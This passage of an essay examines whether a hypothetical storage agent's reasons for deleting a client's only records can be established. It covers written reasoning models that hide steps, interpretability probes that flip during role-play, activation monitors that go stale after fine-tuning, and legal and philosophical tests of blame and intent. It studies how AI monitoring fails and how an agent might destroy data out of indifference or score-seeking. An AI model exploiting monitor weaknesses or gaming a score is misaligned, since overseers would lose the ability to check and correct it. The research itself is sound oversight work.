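A model's written reasoning is also a kind of report, but unlike an answer to a later question, the model writes it before acting. The text then becomes part of the agent's inner state, whether or not it accurately describes the activations that produced it. Its influence on the agent's actions is therefore easy to test. Investigators could change "no backup found" to "backup found" in the storage agent's reasoning and run the agent again from that point. If the agent then behaved differently, the line influenced what it did. If it behaved the same way, the line may have had no influence, or the agent may have got the same information from the file list.

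We have good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to contain important steps, because a network's fixed number of layers limits how many successive steps it can perform before it produces the next token. A longer calculation has to continue through the text. But a model can leave out of the text any step that fits inside the network, as when Claude worked out that the animal that spins webs is a spider without writing the word "spider".

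Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on tests of models before release and finds that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the underlying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. One of the tests uses mathematics problems that the model must solve without writing out any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the hardest problems that earlier models could solve would take a strong student about six minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes.

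OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, links this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from ten equally likely options. Wang and colleagues found that base models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes to a network's design also improved this kind of reasoning. If this pattern holds, written reasoning will reveal less as models improve, even if nobody trains them to hide anything.

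Models may also gain more control over what they write in their chains of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models had little such control, and presented this as reassuring for safety. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase it. They describe this control, and the ability to solve problems without writing out the steps, as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. A model may still write out steps it doesn't need to, and it may have no reason to control its reasoning even if it can.

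These findings are another reason not to conclude much from an omission in the storage agent's written reasoning. Noticing that a list contains no second copy is much easier than solving a competition mathematics problem, so a capable agent could notice this without writing anything down.

### Comparison with human self-report

People also invent reasons for what they do. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but the reasons they gave never included its position. When the experimenters suggested that position could have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

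Some researchers connect human introspection closely with consciousness, while others think it is an elaborate illusion, Quanta Magazine notes. But most people's reports are more reliable on some subjects than on others. Someone who reports a headache is usually right, while someone who explains why they preferred one pair of stockings may be guessing. Models may have a similar division. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they can report the contents of one part of their processing, the J-space. If the division exists, their reports about those contents could be more reliable than their explanations of how they did something.

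The human case shows that invented explanations don't make all self-reports worthless, but it gives much less reason to trust a model's. When people guess at their own motives, their guesses are often roughly right because they draw on a theory of human behaviour that comes from long experience of people. A model draws on the same theory but may work very differently. A child who says she carried the 1 in a sum probably did, because a teacher taught her to do it that way. A model may have learned the same explanation from textbooks, but as Lindsey notes, models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use to calculate.

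Models do have one advantage over people as witnesses, because an examiner with access to the weights can test a particular kind of report. The company could restore the storage agent to its state just before the deletion, change only the activations that seem to encode whether a backup exists, and ask the agent whether it knows of one. The company could repeat this hundreds of times with different folders. If the agent's answers followed these changes but not equally large changes to unrelated activations, there would be some reason to believe its reports about backups, though not yet its account of why it deleted the folder.

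## States that change during use and after retraining

Investigators who want to test an agent's reports by altering the activations that encode "no backup" must first identify those activations. They would normally do this by training a probe on examples from another occasion, such as a set of short tests or an earlier version of the agent. This assumes that a pattern of activations means the same thing on both occasions. But the meaning can change as the text grows during a task, even though the weights stay fixed, or when developers retrain the model, which changes the weights.

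### A direction that flips during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, is affected as its text grows longer. They collected yes/no questions with clear answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. They then trained a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and answers whose activations lie further along it score as more "factual".

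To summarise how well the direction works, the researchers calculated a margin. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Suppose there are two questions. On the first, the right answer scores 3 and the wrong answer −2, a difference of 5. On the second, the scores are 1 and −1, a difference of 2. The margin is the sum of these differences, 7. If a conversation changes the scores on the first question to −1 and 2 and leaves the second alone, the margin becomes −3 + 2 = −1. A negative margin means that, on balance, the probe gives wrong answers higher scores for being factual than right ones.

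One short exchange was enough to produce a negative margin. In it, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including the claim that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After this exchange, the direction classified new science questions backwards, and a direction for ethical and unethical answers also flipped.

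The probe had probably found something like "the answer this conversation calls for", which is normally the true answer. So the researchers trained another probe on examples that included opposite-day versions of the questions. To do well, this probe had to find a direction that picked out true answers whether or not the model was playing the game.

Even this direction flipped in longer conversations. One was a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had not taken part in either conversation, but the researchers inserted the scripts as if it had. The margin for general facts held up fairly well, while the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern:

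| Questions about | No earlier text | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras results are easier to interpret because the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is disputed. A conversation about consciousness in which Gemma wrote its own replies had a similar effect, so the flip didn't depend on using someone else's script.

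Openly fictional text moved the margin much less than the conversations did. The margin hardly changed when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more.

### A changed belief or a misread direction

These results could mean that the conversations persuaded the model to change its beliefs. This reading is consistent with the evidence, since general facts survived, the answers changed along with the activations, and the direction had been chosen to withstand opposite day.

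They could also mean that the direction never represented truth. It might represent what the current speaker would sincerely assert. A helpful assistant answering science questions would nearly always assert the truth, so the training examples could not separate the two.

Another experiment favours this second interpretation. It used a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming that they are conscious and the other denying it. As Gemma alternated between the two parts, the direction flipped back and forth. Someone who reads both parts of a play aloud doesn't change their mind with every line. The shift in the chakras conversation was also partly reversible. When the researchers added one exchange in which the user revealed that the model was being evaluated and the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back, though not above zero.

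Lampinen and colleagues likewise think role-play explains their results better than a change of belief. The weak effect of stories fits this explanation, because a model that has finished telling a story goes back to answering questions as itself.

As with the model that plays a doctor from 1700, it is unclear whether the model keeps track of the truth while it plays a part. Researchers could add role-play conversations to the probe's training data, as they did with opposite day, and search for a direction that stays fixed. If repeated searches found none, it would be more plausible that the model has no view about chakras apart from the part it is playing.

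The study also covers only a few conversations, and because it measures activations after the answer, it cannot show that they caused the answer. A separate experiment intervened before the answer, using a direction that normally made Gemma more likely to say "yes". The intervention still had this effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "yes" less likely. An intervention that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. Larger models may also have this problem, since the flips were most dramatic in the largest version of Gemma 3 and hardly appeared in the smallest.

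In the storage case, a probe trained on short tests might misread an agent hundreds of steps into its job, especially if the earlier text had treated the client's folder as safely copied. Checking the probe on unrelated facts wouldn't expose the error, because such facts were still classified correctly in Gemma. A better check would start from the agent's text just before the deletion, add folders whose backup status is known, and see whether the probe still classifies them correctly.

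### Monitors that go stale after an update

Retraining affects the probes that companies use to monitor deployed models, for instance to flag harmful requests. A company typically trains a monitor once and keeps using it while the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this practice on two open models, with monitors for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. The test covered 12 kinds of update, six layers and five training samples, which gave 2,520 usable combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

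Some of the updates quantised the model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. After quantisation, a monitor's AUC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cells, and it never fell below 0.70, the level below which Duan regards a monitor as unusable. Fine-tuning did much more damage, lowering AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cells, and in 54% when it started from an already quantised model. In about one cell in seven, AUC ended up below 0.70.

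A plausible reason for the difference is that quantisation is designed to preserve a model's computations, while fine-tuning can reorganise them as long as the outputs improve. But the percentages are not a forecast for any particular company. Many cells differ only in the layer or the sample used to train the probe, so the 2,520 results are far from independent.

Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cells for the monitor of personal information, but only 8% for the monitor of requests the model should refuse. Fine-tuning on refusals and safety left the refusal monitor comparatively stable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe that detects it.

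### Drift and erasure

A monitor can stop working because the model no longer has the information (erasure) or because it now encodes the information differently (drift). Suppose a layer's activations consist of two numbers, which are (3, 1) when a prompt contains personal information and (1, 1) when it doesn't. A probe can tell the prompts apart by reading the first number. If fine-tuning causes drift, the activations for the same prompts might become (1, 3) and (1, 1). The old probe would then read 1 both times and do no better than guessing, but a new probe could tell the prompts apart by reading the second number. If fine-tuning instead erased the information from that layer, the activations might be (1, 1) for both prompts, and no probe at that layer could tell them apart.

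Most of what Duan found was drift. In a sample of 42 cells, probes retrained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. There was also a way to repair the old probes without labelling any new examples:

1. Run the same texts through the old and new models and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a matrix A that turns each new activation h′ into something close to the old activation h for the same text.
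3. Apply the old probe to Ah′.

In the example with two activations, A would swap the numbers. This doesn't require knowing which texts contain personal information. In a further test of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and this realignment repaired them all. The standard for repair was lenient, requiring only that a probe recover at least half its lost AUC or get back above 0.70, but the monitors for personal information returned almost to their original scores. Pairing the activations with the wrong texts made the probes worse, so the method depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

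Drift can also happen quickly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that probes on models still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. Again, a matrix and a constant shift fitted without labels restored them in every case. Rotating the activations undid only about half of the drift.

In the same paper, experimenters trained models to make their activations more like imperfect reconstructions of those activations. The training erased whatever the reconstructions left out, and even newly trained probes could not find it. The models still predicted text as well as before, so good performance after an update doesn't show that the information a monitor reads has survived.

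A realigned probe shows that the model still contains the information, but not that the model still uses it. If a supplier fine-tuned the storage agent to delete old folders whether or not they were backed up, the agent might still detect missing backups, but this would no longer affect what it deleted. A representationalist would then have to ask whether the updated agent was still in the same state.

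Realignment also requires activations from both versions. If the supplier had replaced the model without keeping a copy, investigators could train an accurate probe for the new agent but could not check what it showed about the agent that deleted the records.

### Fixed thresholds and portable monitors

A monitor can also start to fail after an update without any change in its AUC. The monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update raises every score by the same amount, even though many more scores may then cross the threshold.

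Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags about 1% of these prompts. If an update adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags about 9%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this in publicly released models. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before an update. After the update, the false-alarm rate had at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. In another comparison, false alarms nearly vanished, but the monitor caught only 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%. Under Duan's criteria, which use AUC, none of these monitors would have counted as stale.

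Realignment did not reliably fix this problem. The false alarm rate was still wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases tested with one method of fitting the map, and in 13 of them with another. A simpler repair worked better. The researchers ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. This brought the false alarm rate back to the target in all nine comparisons in the first group.

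The same issue would arise if investigators used a probe to decide whether the storage agent had registered the missing backup. They would need a yes-or-no answer, but a score that meant "yes" in one version of the agent might mean "probably not" in the next. A high AUC wouldn't rule this out, because it measures only how well the probe ranks cases.

A different approach is to build monitors that don't depend on a model's particular code. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations for a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For activations u and v, the angle is

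arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

In the earlier example of drift, (3, 1) and (1, 3) make the same angle with (1, 1), so swapping the numbers makes no difference. The researchers join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long list before measuring the angles. With 300 anchors, every example has 300 coordinates, whatever the size of the model. Using a probe on a new model only requires running the anchors through that model.

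On average, probes transferred to a different model in this way kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, so a probe that scored 0.90 on its own model would score 0.84 if it kept 85% of its advantage. The results varied widely between tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, transferred probes for the right answers did about as well as the originals, with an AUC of 0.96. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, AUC fell from 0.89 to about 0.73.

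These probes also worked better than ordinary ones after a model was updated. But transfer to the new model sometimes failed even when a probe trained on that model could detect the property well. The successes suggest that two models can represent the same similarities between cases, even when no single direction means the same thing in both. That gives some meaning to the claim that a new version of a model is in "the same state" as the old one, but the claim would need to be tested separately for each state.

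### Identical behaviour, different responses to training

Two systems can behave identically now but respond differently to further training. For example, a small network might multiply its input by a weight w₁, replace any negative result with zero, and then multiply by a second weight w₂. A copy with weights 1 and 4 gives the same output for every input as a copy with weights 2 and 2. Both give 4 for an input of 1.

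Now suppose training pushes down the output for an input of 1. The standard rule changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, which here equals the other weight. With a step size of 0.1, the first copy's weights become 0.6 and 3.9, and its output falls to 2.34. The second copy's weights both become 1.8, and its output falls only to 3.24.

Wang (2026), in *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics*, builds a general theory of such cases, which were already known. As in Moore's work on machines, two states count as equivalent only if no permitted experiment can distinguish them, but here the experiments include further training. On this definition, even an exhaustive test of present behaviour may miss part of a learning system's state.

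The difference can even lie outside the weights. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight. One, m, is of recent gradients, which indicate how changing the weight would affect the error, and the other, v, is of their squares. In a simplified version, the size of each step is proportional to m/√v. If one copy of a model has m = 1 and v = 4 for some weight, and another has m = 2 and v = 16, the next step is 0.5 in both. Suppose the following gradient g is 2 in both copies, and that the averages are updated by

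m → 0.9m + 0.1g, v → 0.99v + 0.01g²

The two copies had the same weights, behaved identically and took the same first step in training. The next step was 0.55 in the first copy and about 0.50 in the second.

Wang tested this prediction on Mistral-7B, an open language model. As the theory predicts, states matched in this way diverged in all 12 tests with later training data, but never when the gradients were zero. The direction of the divergence depended on the data. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed a preliminary check on whether training could bring it into suitably matched states, so the evidence for this effect comes only from Mistral-7B.

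A hidden difference of this kind would not help the storage company explain why the agent deleted the records, because it played no part in the deletion. But it could matter a great deal afterwards. Two copies of the agent might pass and fail exactly the same tests, then receive the same training to protect files that have no backup. One might learn to protect databases as well, while the other learned to protect only folders. That would not be enough to conclude that they had wanted different things all along. Still, people do distinguish a firm commitment from one that a single conversation would undo, even if both lead to the same actions until then.

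### The model, the conversation or the character

When weights, text and stored memory can change separately, it is unclear what "the agent" refers to in "the agent knew". The same weights may be running for thousands of customers at once, and only one of those runs involved the client's folder.

Chalmers takes up this question in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. As Congdon summarises the discussion, there are four candidates for what a user is talking to:

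- The model: the weights are the same for every user, but they are only numbers and do nothing until a computer runs them.
- A hardware instance: this is a particular set of chips running the model. But one set of chips handles many conversations, and a conversation can move from one set to another without the user noticing.
- A virtual instance: this is a running copy of the model that persists while different machines take turns implementing it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart, which is real and reliable even though no single computer holds it throughout. The difficulty is that a provider can switch to another model in the middle of a conversation, apparently without replacing whatever the user was talking to.
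- A thread: this is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the step before.

Chalmers favours the thread, whose steps are linked by something like memory. His proposal therefore resembles psychological theories of personal identity, on which a person continues to exist through memories and other mental connections rather than through having the same body. In the television series *Severance*, office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home. On a psychological theory, each body houses two people. Similarly, two conversations with the same model would involve two interlocutors.

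Congdon objects that one could alternate between two different models at every token and probably still get coherent text. No single model would then be behind the thread, so Congdon concludes that threads exist, if at all, only at the scale of individual tokens. This doesn't refute the definition, because a thread requires inherited text, not a constant model. But it does show that a thread doesn't guarantee that the inherited text is processed the same way throughout. If the supplier had switched models halfway through the storage job, the second model would have inherited the list of files, but one model could have registered from that list that there was no backup while the other missed it.

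One thread can also contain several characters. In another of Congdon's examples, a user tells a model to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The conversation continues, but without the personality the user had been talking to.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the character a language model simulates has a mind, but the model itself does not. On its interpretationist view, a character has mental states because attributing them helps people predict the conversation. It therefore doesn't matter whether one model or several produce the character's words, as long as the psychological pattern continues.

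The scripted argument about consciousness gives this view some support. The "factuality" direction changed with each speaker, even though the argument was a single thread run on a single set of weights. Treating the characters as the believers gives each a steady opinion, while treating the thread as the believer means it reversed its opinion at every turn. That is a reason to attribute whatever the direction represents to the characters, but it doesn't show that the direction represents a real belief, because the model could just be keeping track of what each character thinks, as a novelist does.

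The choice between thread and character rarely matters for an agent that plays one role throughout a job, as the storage agent presumably did. The choice between the model and a particular run matters more, and some states can belong to the model while others belong to a run. The agent's standing tendencies would belong to the weights, perhaps together with the company's instructions, and every copy would share them. What the agent registered about this folder would belong to one run.

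An update can separate these owners. Suppose the supplier replaces the model a week after the deletion, and the company then reopens the old conversation to ask the agent why it deleted the folder. If threads persist through a change of model, the company is talking to the same interlocutor. But the new weights played no part in the deletion, and the new model's only information about it is the inherited text. It might answer "I thought there was a backup", but that would be no better evidence of why the folder was deleted than the opinion of anyone else who had read the log.

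## Whether an AI system can be blamed if its states cannot be identified

Suppose the storage company has rerun the agent, probed its activations and asked it for an explanation, and still can't say whether it deleted the client's records out of ignorance, indifference or score-seeking. There is a simple argument that nobody may then blame the agent:

1. Blame requires certain states in whoever receives it, such as knowledge, control and intention.
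2. We may blame someone only if we have good grounds for attributing those states to them.
3. We lack such grounds for complex AI systems that keep changing.
4. So we may not blame such systems.

The conclusion is about what we may do, so the agent could still deserve blame, just as a guilty defendant can deserve a conviction that the evidence doesn't support.

Blame depends on inner states because it responds to more than the damage. In a 1962 lecture, the philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that if someone treads on your hand, it hurts as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but you resent it only if they did it out of contempt. He said we react to the quality of the person's will.

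Philosophers usually group the requirements for blame under control and awareness. On a popular account, people control an action if they can notice the reasons for and against it and respond to them. This doesn't require deliberation, since someone who jumps into a river to save a child without a second thought is responding to a reason. Awareness covers what people are doing, whether it is wrong, its likely consequences, and at least one acceptable alternative. People can have this awareness without attending to it, as when a driver gets home safely while thinking about something else.

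### Negligence

Blame does not always require a guilty state of mind, because people can be blamed for negligence. We blame a driver who hits a cyclist while looking at a phone, even though the driver didn't know the cyclist was there, because a reasonable driver would have been watching the road. Recklessness does require a particular state of mind. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, a reckless person must consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

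If the storage agent can be negligent, the company may not need to know which explanation is true. An agent that mistook a similarly named folder for a backup was careless if a careful agent would have compared the contents first. Indifference and score-seeking are more serious than carelessness. A 1989 draft criminal code for England and Wales let a more serious mental state satisfy the requirement for a less serious one. The same reasoning would support a charge of carelessness under all three explanations.

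But negligence also requires the ability to have taken more care. A smoke detector that misses a fire has failed to meet a standard, but it was not negligent, because it lacked that ability. To call the storage agent negligent, we need grounds for thinking that it could have noticed the missing backup and acted on it. Examiners can test this capacity repeatedly, for example by giving the agent a hundred folders with misleading names and seeing whether it checks them when the stakes are clear.

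Judging negligence also requires a standard of care. The standard for a clerk may not suit an agent that can compare thousands of files in seconds but might miss things any clerk would notice.

### How strong the grounds must be

The premise that we need good grounds is hard to deny, but how strong they must be depends on what we want to do. Criminal courts usually require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts in many countries require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Ordinary criticism requires even less, since anyone can call the deletion a bad decision without a theory of what went on inside the agent.

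Suppose that, given the evidence, the probability of ignorance is 30%, of indifference 45% and of score-seeking 25%. None of these explanations is more likely than not. But under both indifference and score-seeking, the agent knew there was no backup, so the probability that it knew is 70%. Although its motive remains unidentified, this would satisfy the civil standard for a finding of knowledge, but not the criminal one.

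Courts demand more evidence before they punish because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong. It is unclear how far this reason applies to AI. If the storage agent cannot suffer, blaming it wrongly does it little harm, though it may distract from the people who built or deployed it. If it can suffer, the usual reasons for caution apply. The argument from unidentified states is therefore stronger against punishment than against criticism.

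### How we read human minds

We can't observe other people's intentions directly either. In *R v Moloney*, an English murder case from the 1980s, the trial judge told the jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and look into his mind. They had to infer his intent from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Courts can imprison people on the basis of such inferences, so we need a reason to reject them for machines, especially since examiners can look inside an AI system and run it again.

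Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, give a reason to doubt that behaviour reveals an AI system's states, although they discuss consciousness rather than knowledge or intent. They start from John Stuart Mill's argument, which infers that other people have feelings from the fact that they have bodies like mine and behave in ways that I know my own feelings cause. Similar behaviour supports this conclusion only if it probably has a similar cause. If we learned that a hidden puppeteer was moving someone's limbs, the movements would no longer be evidence of feelings. Humans and many animals share relevant biology and an evolutionary history in which consciousness was plausibly useful, but language models behave like us because developers trained them on human text. Babic and Wilson think the resemblance therefore loses most of its value as evidence.

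One of their examples is a "yap score" that testers found OpenAI's o3 model using to avoid being long-winded, which made it seem more trustworthy. A person who keeps to the point may reveal something about their character, but this model was following a score. For the same reason, an apology from the storage agent would be poor evidence of regret.

Part of this argument extends to knowledge and intention. Jurors assume that a defendant perceives the world much as they do and wants what people usually want, and they can't assume this of an AI system. But a belief or an intention, understood as a mental-like state, is defined by what it does, and an examiner can test for that without assuming the system resembles a human.

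Babic and Wilson doubt that studying a network's internals can help. They argue that its weights keep changing, and that explanations fitted to its outputs afterwards only show what might have produced them. If Alice is late for class, she may have overslept or be stuck in traffic, and knowing that either would explain her lateness doesn't tell us which happened. This seems too pessimistic about mental-like states. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a task. The methods they discuss vary a system's inputs or fit simpler models to it. Researchers can also intervene on its activations, which can rule out some explanations even if several remain.

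How far we lack good grounds therefore depends on the state. The lack is most serious for what the agent registered during a single run, and much less serious for the tendencies and capacities of a system we can still test.

### Whether blame requires consciousness

If blame required conscious experience, it would be much harder to justify blaming an AI system. Some philosophers think it does, because moral agents respond to moral reasons through conscious emotions such as guilt and empathy. They add that it makes no sense to punish something that can't suffer.

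Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, defends the opposite view with what he calls the Epistemic Challenge. In its basic form, the challenge is that people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing whether others are conscious, so consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders gave an early version in 2004, and Mark Coeckelbergh later argued that we blame people based on how they appear to us. Like the argument that we may not blame the storage agent, the Epistemic Challenge starts from our inability to verify a state, but its conclusion is that blame never required that state.

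Critics reply that we do know other humans are conscious. They also distinguish what is true from what we can check. Leonard Dung, writing about which beings matter morally, points out that water could be H₂O even if nobody could test its chemical structure.

Gudmunsen answers the first objection by limiting the challenge to non-humans. He answers the second by imagining a planet where half of the watery liquid is H₂O and half is another compound, and nobody can tell them apart. The inhabitants' word "water" would refer to both. He concludes that the conditions for applying a concept can't depend on something its users cannot find out.

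The analogy is doubtful because the inhabitants apply "water" to both liquids without hesitation, whereas we blame other humans, whom we know to be conscious, but hesitate to blame machines. That hesitation may be a prejudice, but it could also mean that consciousness is part of what we care about.

A better argument against the requirement is that the only awareness needed to act responsibly seems to be access consciousness. The fact that a folder has no backup could be available to guide an agent's actions whether or not the agent feels anything. People also ordinarily distinguish the capacity to act from the capacity to feel. The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found in 2007 that people attribute a great deal of agency to God but little experience, and the reverse to frogs. If the purpose of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel guilty, blaming an unfeeling agent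 would be pointless, but the agent could still have shown disregard for the client.

### Unknown states and absent states

Babic and Wilson stress that failing to establish that an AI system is conscious doesn't show that it isn't. The same distinction matters for knowledge and intention. If we can't tell whether the storage agent knew, we should withhold some kinds of blame for now, though better evidence could change our minds. If the agent can't know anything, we should never blame it.

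In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models lack the inner states that responsibility requires. On this view, responsible agents have commitments, which they can stand by, revise or disown. Having commitments requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to take an action as one's own. A thermometer that gives the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means something only to us. Keshet puts language models in the same category because they compute probabilities learned from text, and picking a token at random from those probabilities adds variety to the output but doesn't make the model its author.

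List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, reaches a more favourable conclusion. List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, proposes three conditions for free will:

- **Intentional agency:** the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the relevant state, it would not have acted as it did, and with that state, it would have done the same in similar circumstances.

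We should attribute free will to a system if we have good explanatory reasons to think it meets these conditions. A chess computer doesn't qualify, because a fixed rule that assigns a move to each position explains its play just as well. A more complex system might qualify even if its software is deterministic. The exact state of its circuits may allow only one next step, but its beliefs and goals are a coarser description of the system and may be compatible with several.

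List regards free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. An agent also needs the capacity for moral thought, which great apes largely lack even though they plausibly make choices. List doesn't try to establish that any current AI system has free will.

List treats the fact that we need beliefs and goals to explain a system as evidence that it really has them. Keshet replies that such descriptions are useful for prediction but don't show that the states mean anything to the system. This disagreement about explanation needn't extend to sampling, because List's account doesn't rely on randomness. Someone who predictably orders a soft drink in every restaurant still chooses it.

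Keshet's case depends heavily on how language models work and how developers train them, but neither settles what a trained network has come to represent. He also notes that a model can output a firm claim that people should keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without reconciling the two. This inconsistency is some evidence that the model lacks commitments, but behaviour can differ between systems. An agent that kept an undertaking through a long job and corrected its own lapses would be a harder case for his argument.

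In the storage case, a belief or goal made the difference under each explanation, whether it was a false belief that a backup existed, the aim of tidying, or the aim of scoring well. Investigators could therefore have grounds for saying that the agent controlled the deletion, in List's sense, before they knew which explanation was true.

### Knowing that the action is one's own

Keshet requires agents to take actions as their own, and this may be the main obstacle to AI systems being morally responsible. Systems can already predict consequences and compare options, and nothing in principle stops them from representing some actions as wrong. It is less clear what it would take for a system to know that it is the one acting.

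Suppose Marta has COVID but has misread her test. As she leaves for the cinema, a neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID!" If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that someone called Marta is doing something wrong but not that she is doing it herself. We wouldn't blame her for going.

More information about the world doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a variation on a thought experiment by David Lewis, two robots share a room and know every fact about it that a book could contain, including that one robot is beeping and the other is talking. Neither can work out from these facts alone which robot it is.

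This could be a practical problem for an AI agent. If several copies of a model were tidying the same storage, one might read in a log that "agent 7" had deleted the only copy of some records, but not recognize that it was itself agent 7. Telling it its number would help only if it connected the number with its own actions. Examiners could look for that connection by checking whether it tries to undo its own deletions and reports them as its own, but treats other agents' deletions differently.

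Such behaviour may not be enough, because philosophers disagree about what first-person thought requires. Some explain it through conscious experience, and others through how information guides a system's actions. If the first group is right, responsibility requires consciousness after all, and blaming a machine will be much harder to justify.

### Legal definitions of intent

A test of intent would be useful even if no AI system could deserve blame, because some conduct is wrong only when it has a certain purpose. American law prohibits "spoofing", which is placing an order in a financial market with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Traders may legally cancel orders, so a high rate of cancellation doesn't prove spoofing. If a trading program taught itself to spoof, a regulator couldn't identify the offence without some account of what it means for a program to intend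 something.

Definitions of intent for learning algorithms can be adapted from English and American criminal law. For an action a and a result x, there are three main kinds:

- **Direct intent:** the agent could have acted differently, can observe or infer whether x happens, foresees that a could cause x, and aims at x. One test of the aim is whether the agent would have done something else if a could not have led to x. The result need not be likely, since an assassin who fires from a great distance intends to kill even if the shot will probably miss.
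- **Means-end intent:** a causes x, and x is a necessary step towards something else that the agent directly intends. The law treats this as equivalent to direct intent.
- **Oblique intent:** x is a side effect that the agent considers almost certain if it acts or if it succeeds. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths. The definition makes an exception for agents trying to prevent x, so a surgeon who performs a desperate operation to save a patient doesn't intend the patient's death.

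If the storage agent was ignorant, it directly intended to delete the folder but did not intend the permanent loss of the client's records in any of these senses, because it expected a copy to survive. If it was indifferent, it obliquely intended the loss, which it foresaw but didn't need.

If the system was score-seeking, deleting the folder was a means to a better score, but permanently losing the records was not, because the deletion would have freed just as much space if another copy had existed. On these definitions, the loss is again obliquely intended. One could object that deleting a folder one knows to be the only copy is the same act as destroying the records, which would make their destruction a means too.

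Since oblique intent is sometimes enough for a murder conviction, a court might not need to distinguish indifference from score-seeking. It would need to know what the agent expected, and how strongly. If the agent assigned only a 60% probability to there being no backup, it did not regard the loss as almost certain, and recklessness would be a better description. A probe that sorts folders into "backup" and "no backup" doesn't measure that probability. Some systems may have no such estimate, because many reinforcement learning algorithms choose actions without explicitly predicting the results.

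### Comparing an agent with its alternatives

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures evidence of intention without looking for beliefs or aims inside the system. The method compares how likely the agent is to bring about a result with how likely it would be if it had done everything possible to cause the result, or everything possible to avoid it. If these three probabilities are P, P_max and P_min, then

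agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the agent's choices could affect the result. The quotient is 1 if the agent acts as if trying its hardest to cause the result, and 0 if it acts as if trying its hardest to avoid it. When agency is low, the result hardly depends on what the agent does, so we can learn little from the quotient.

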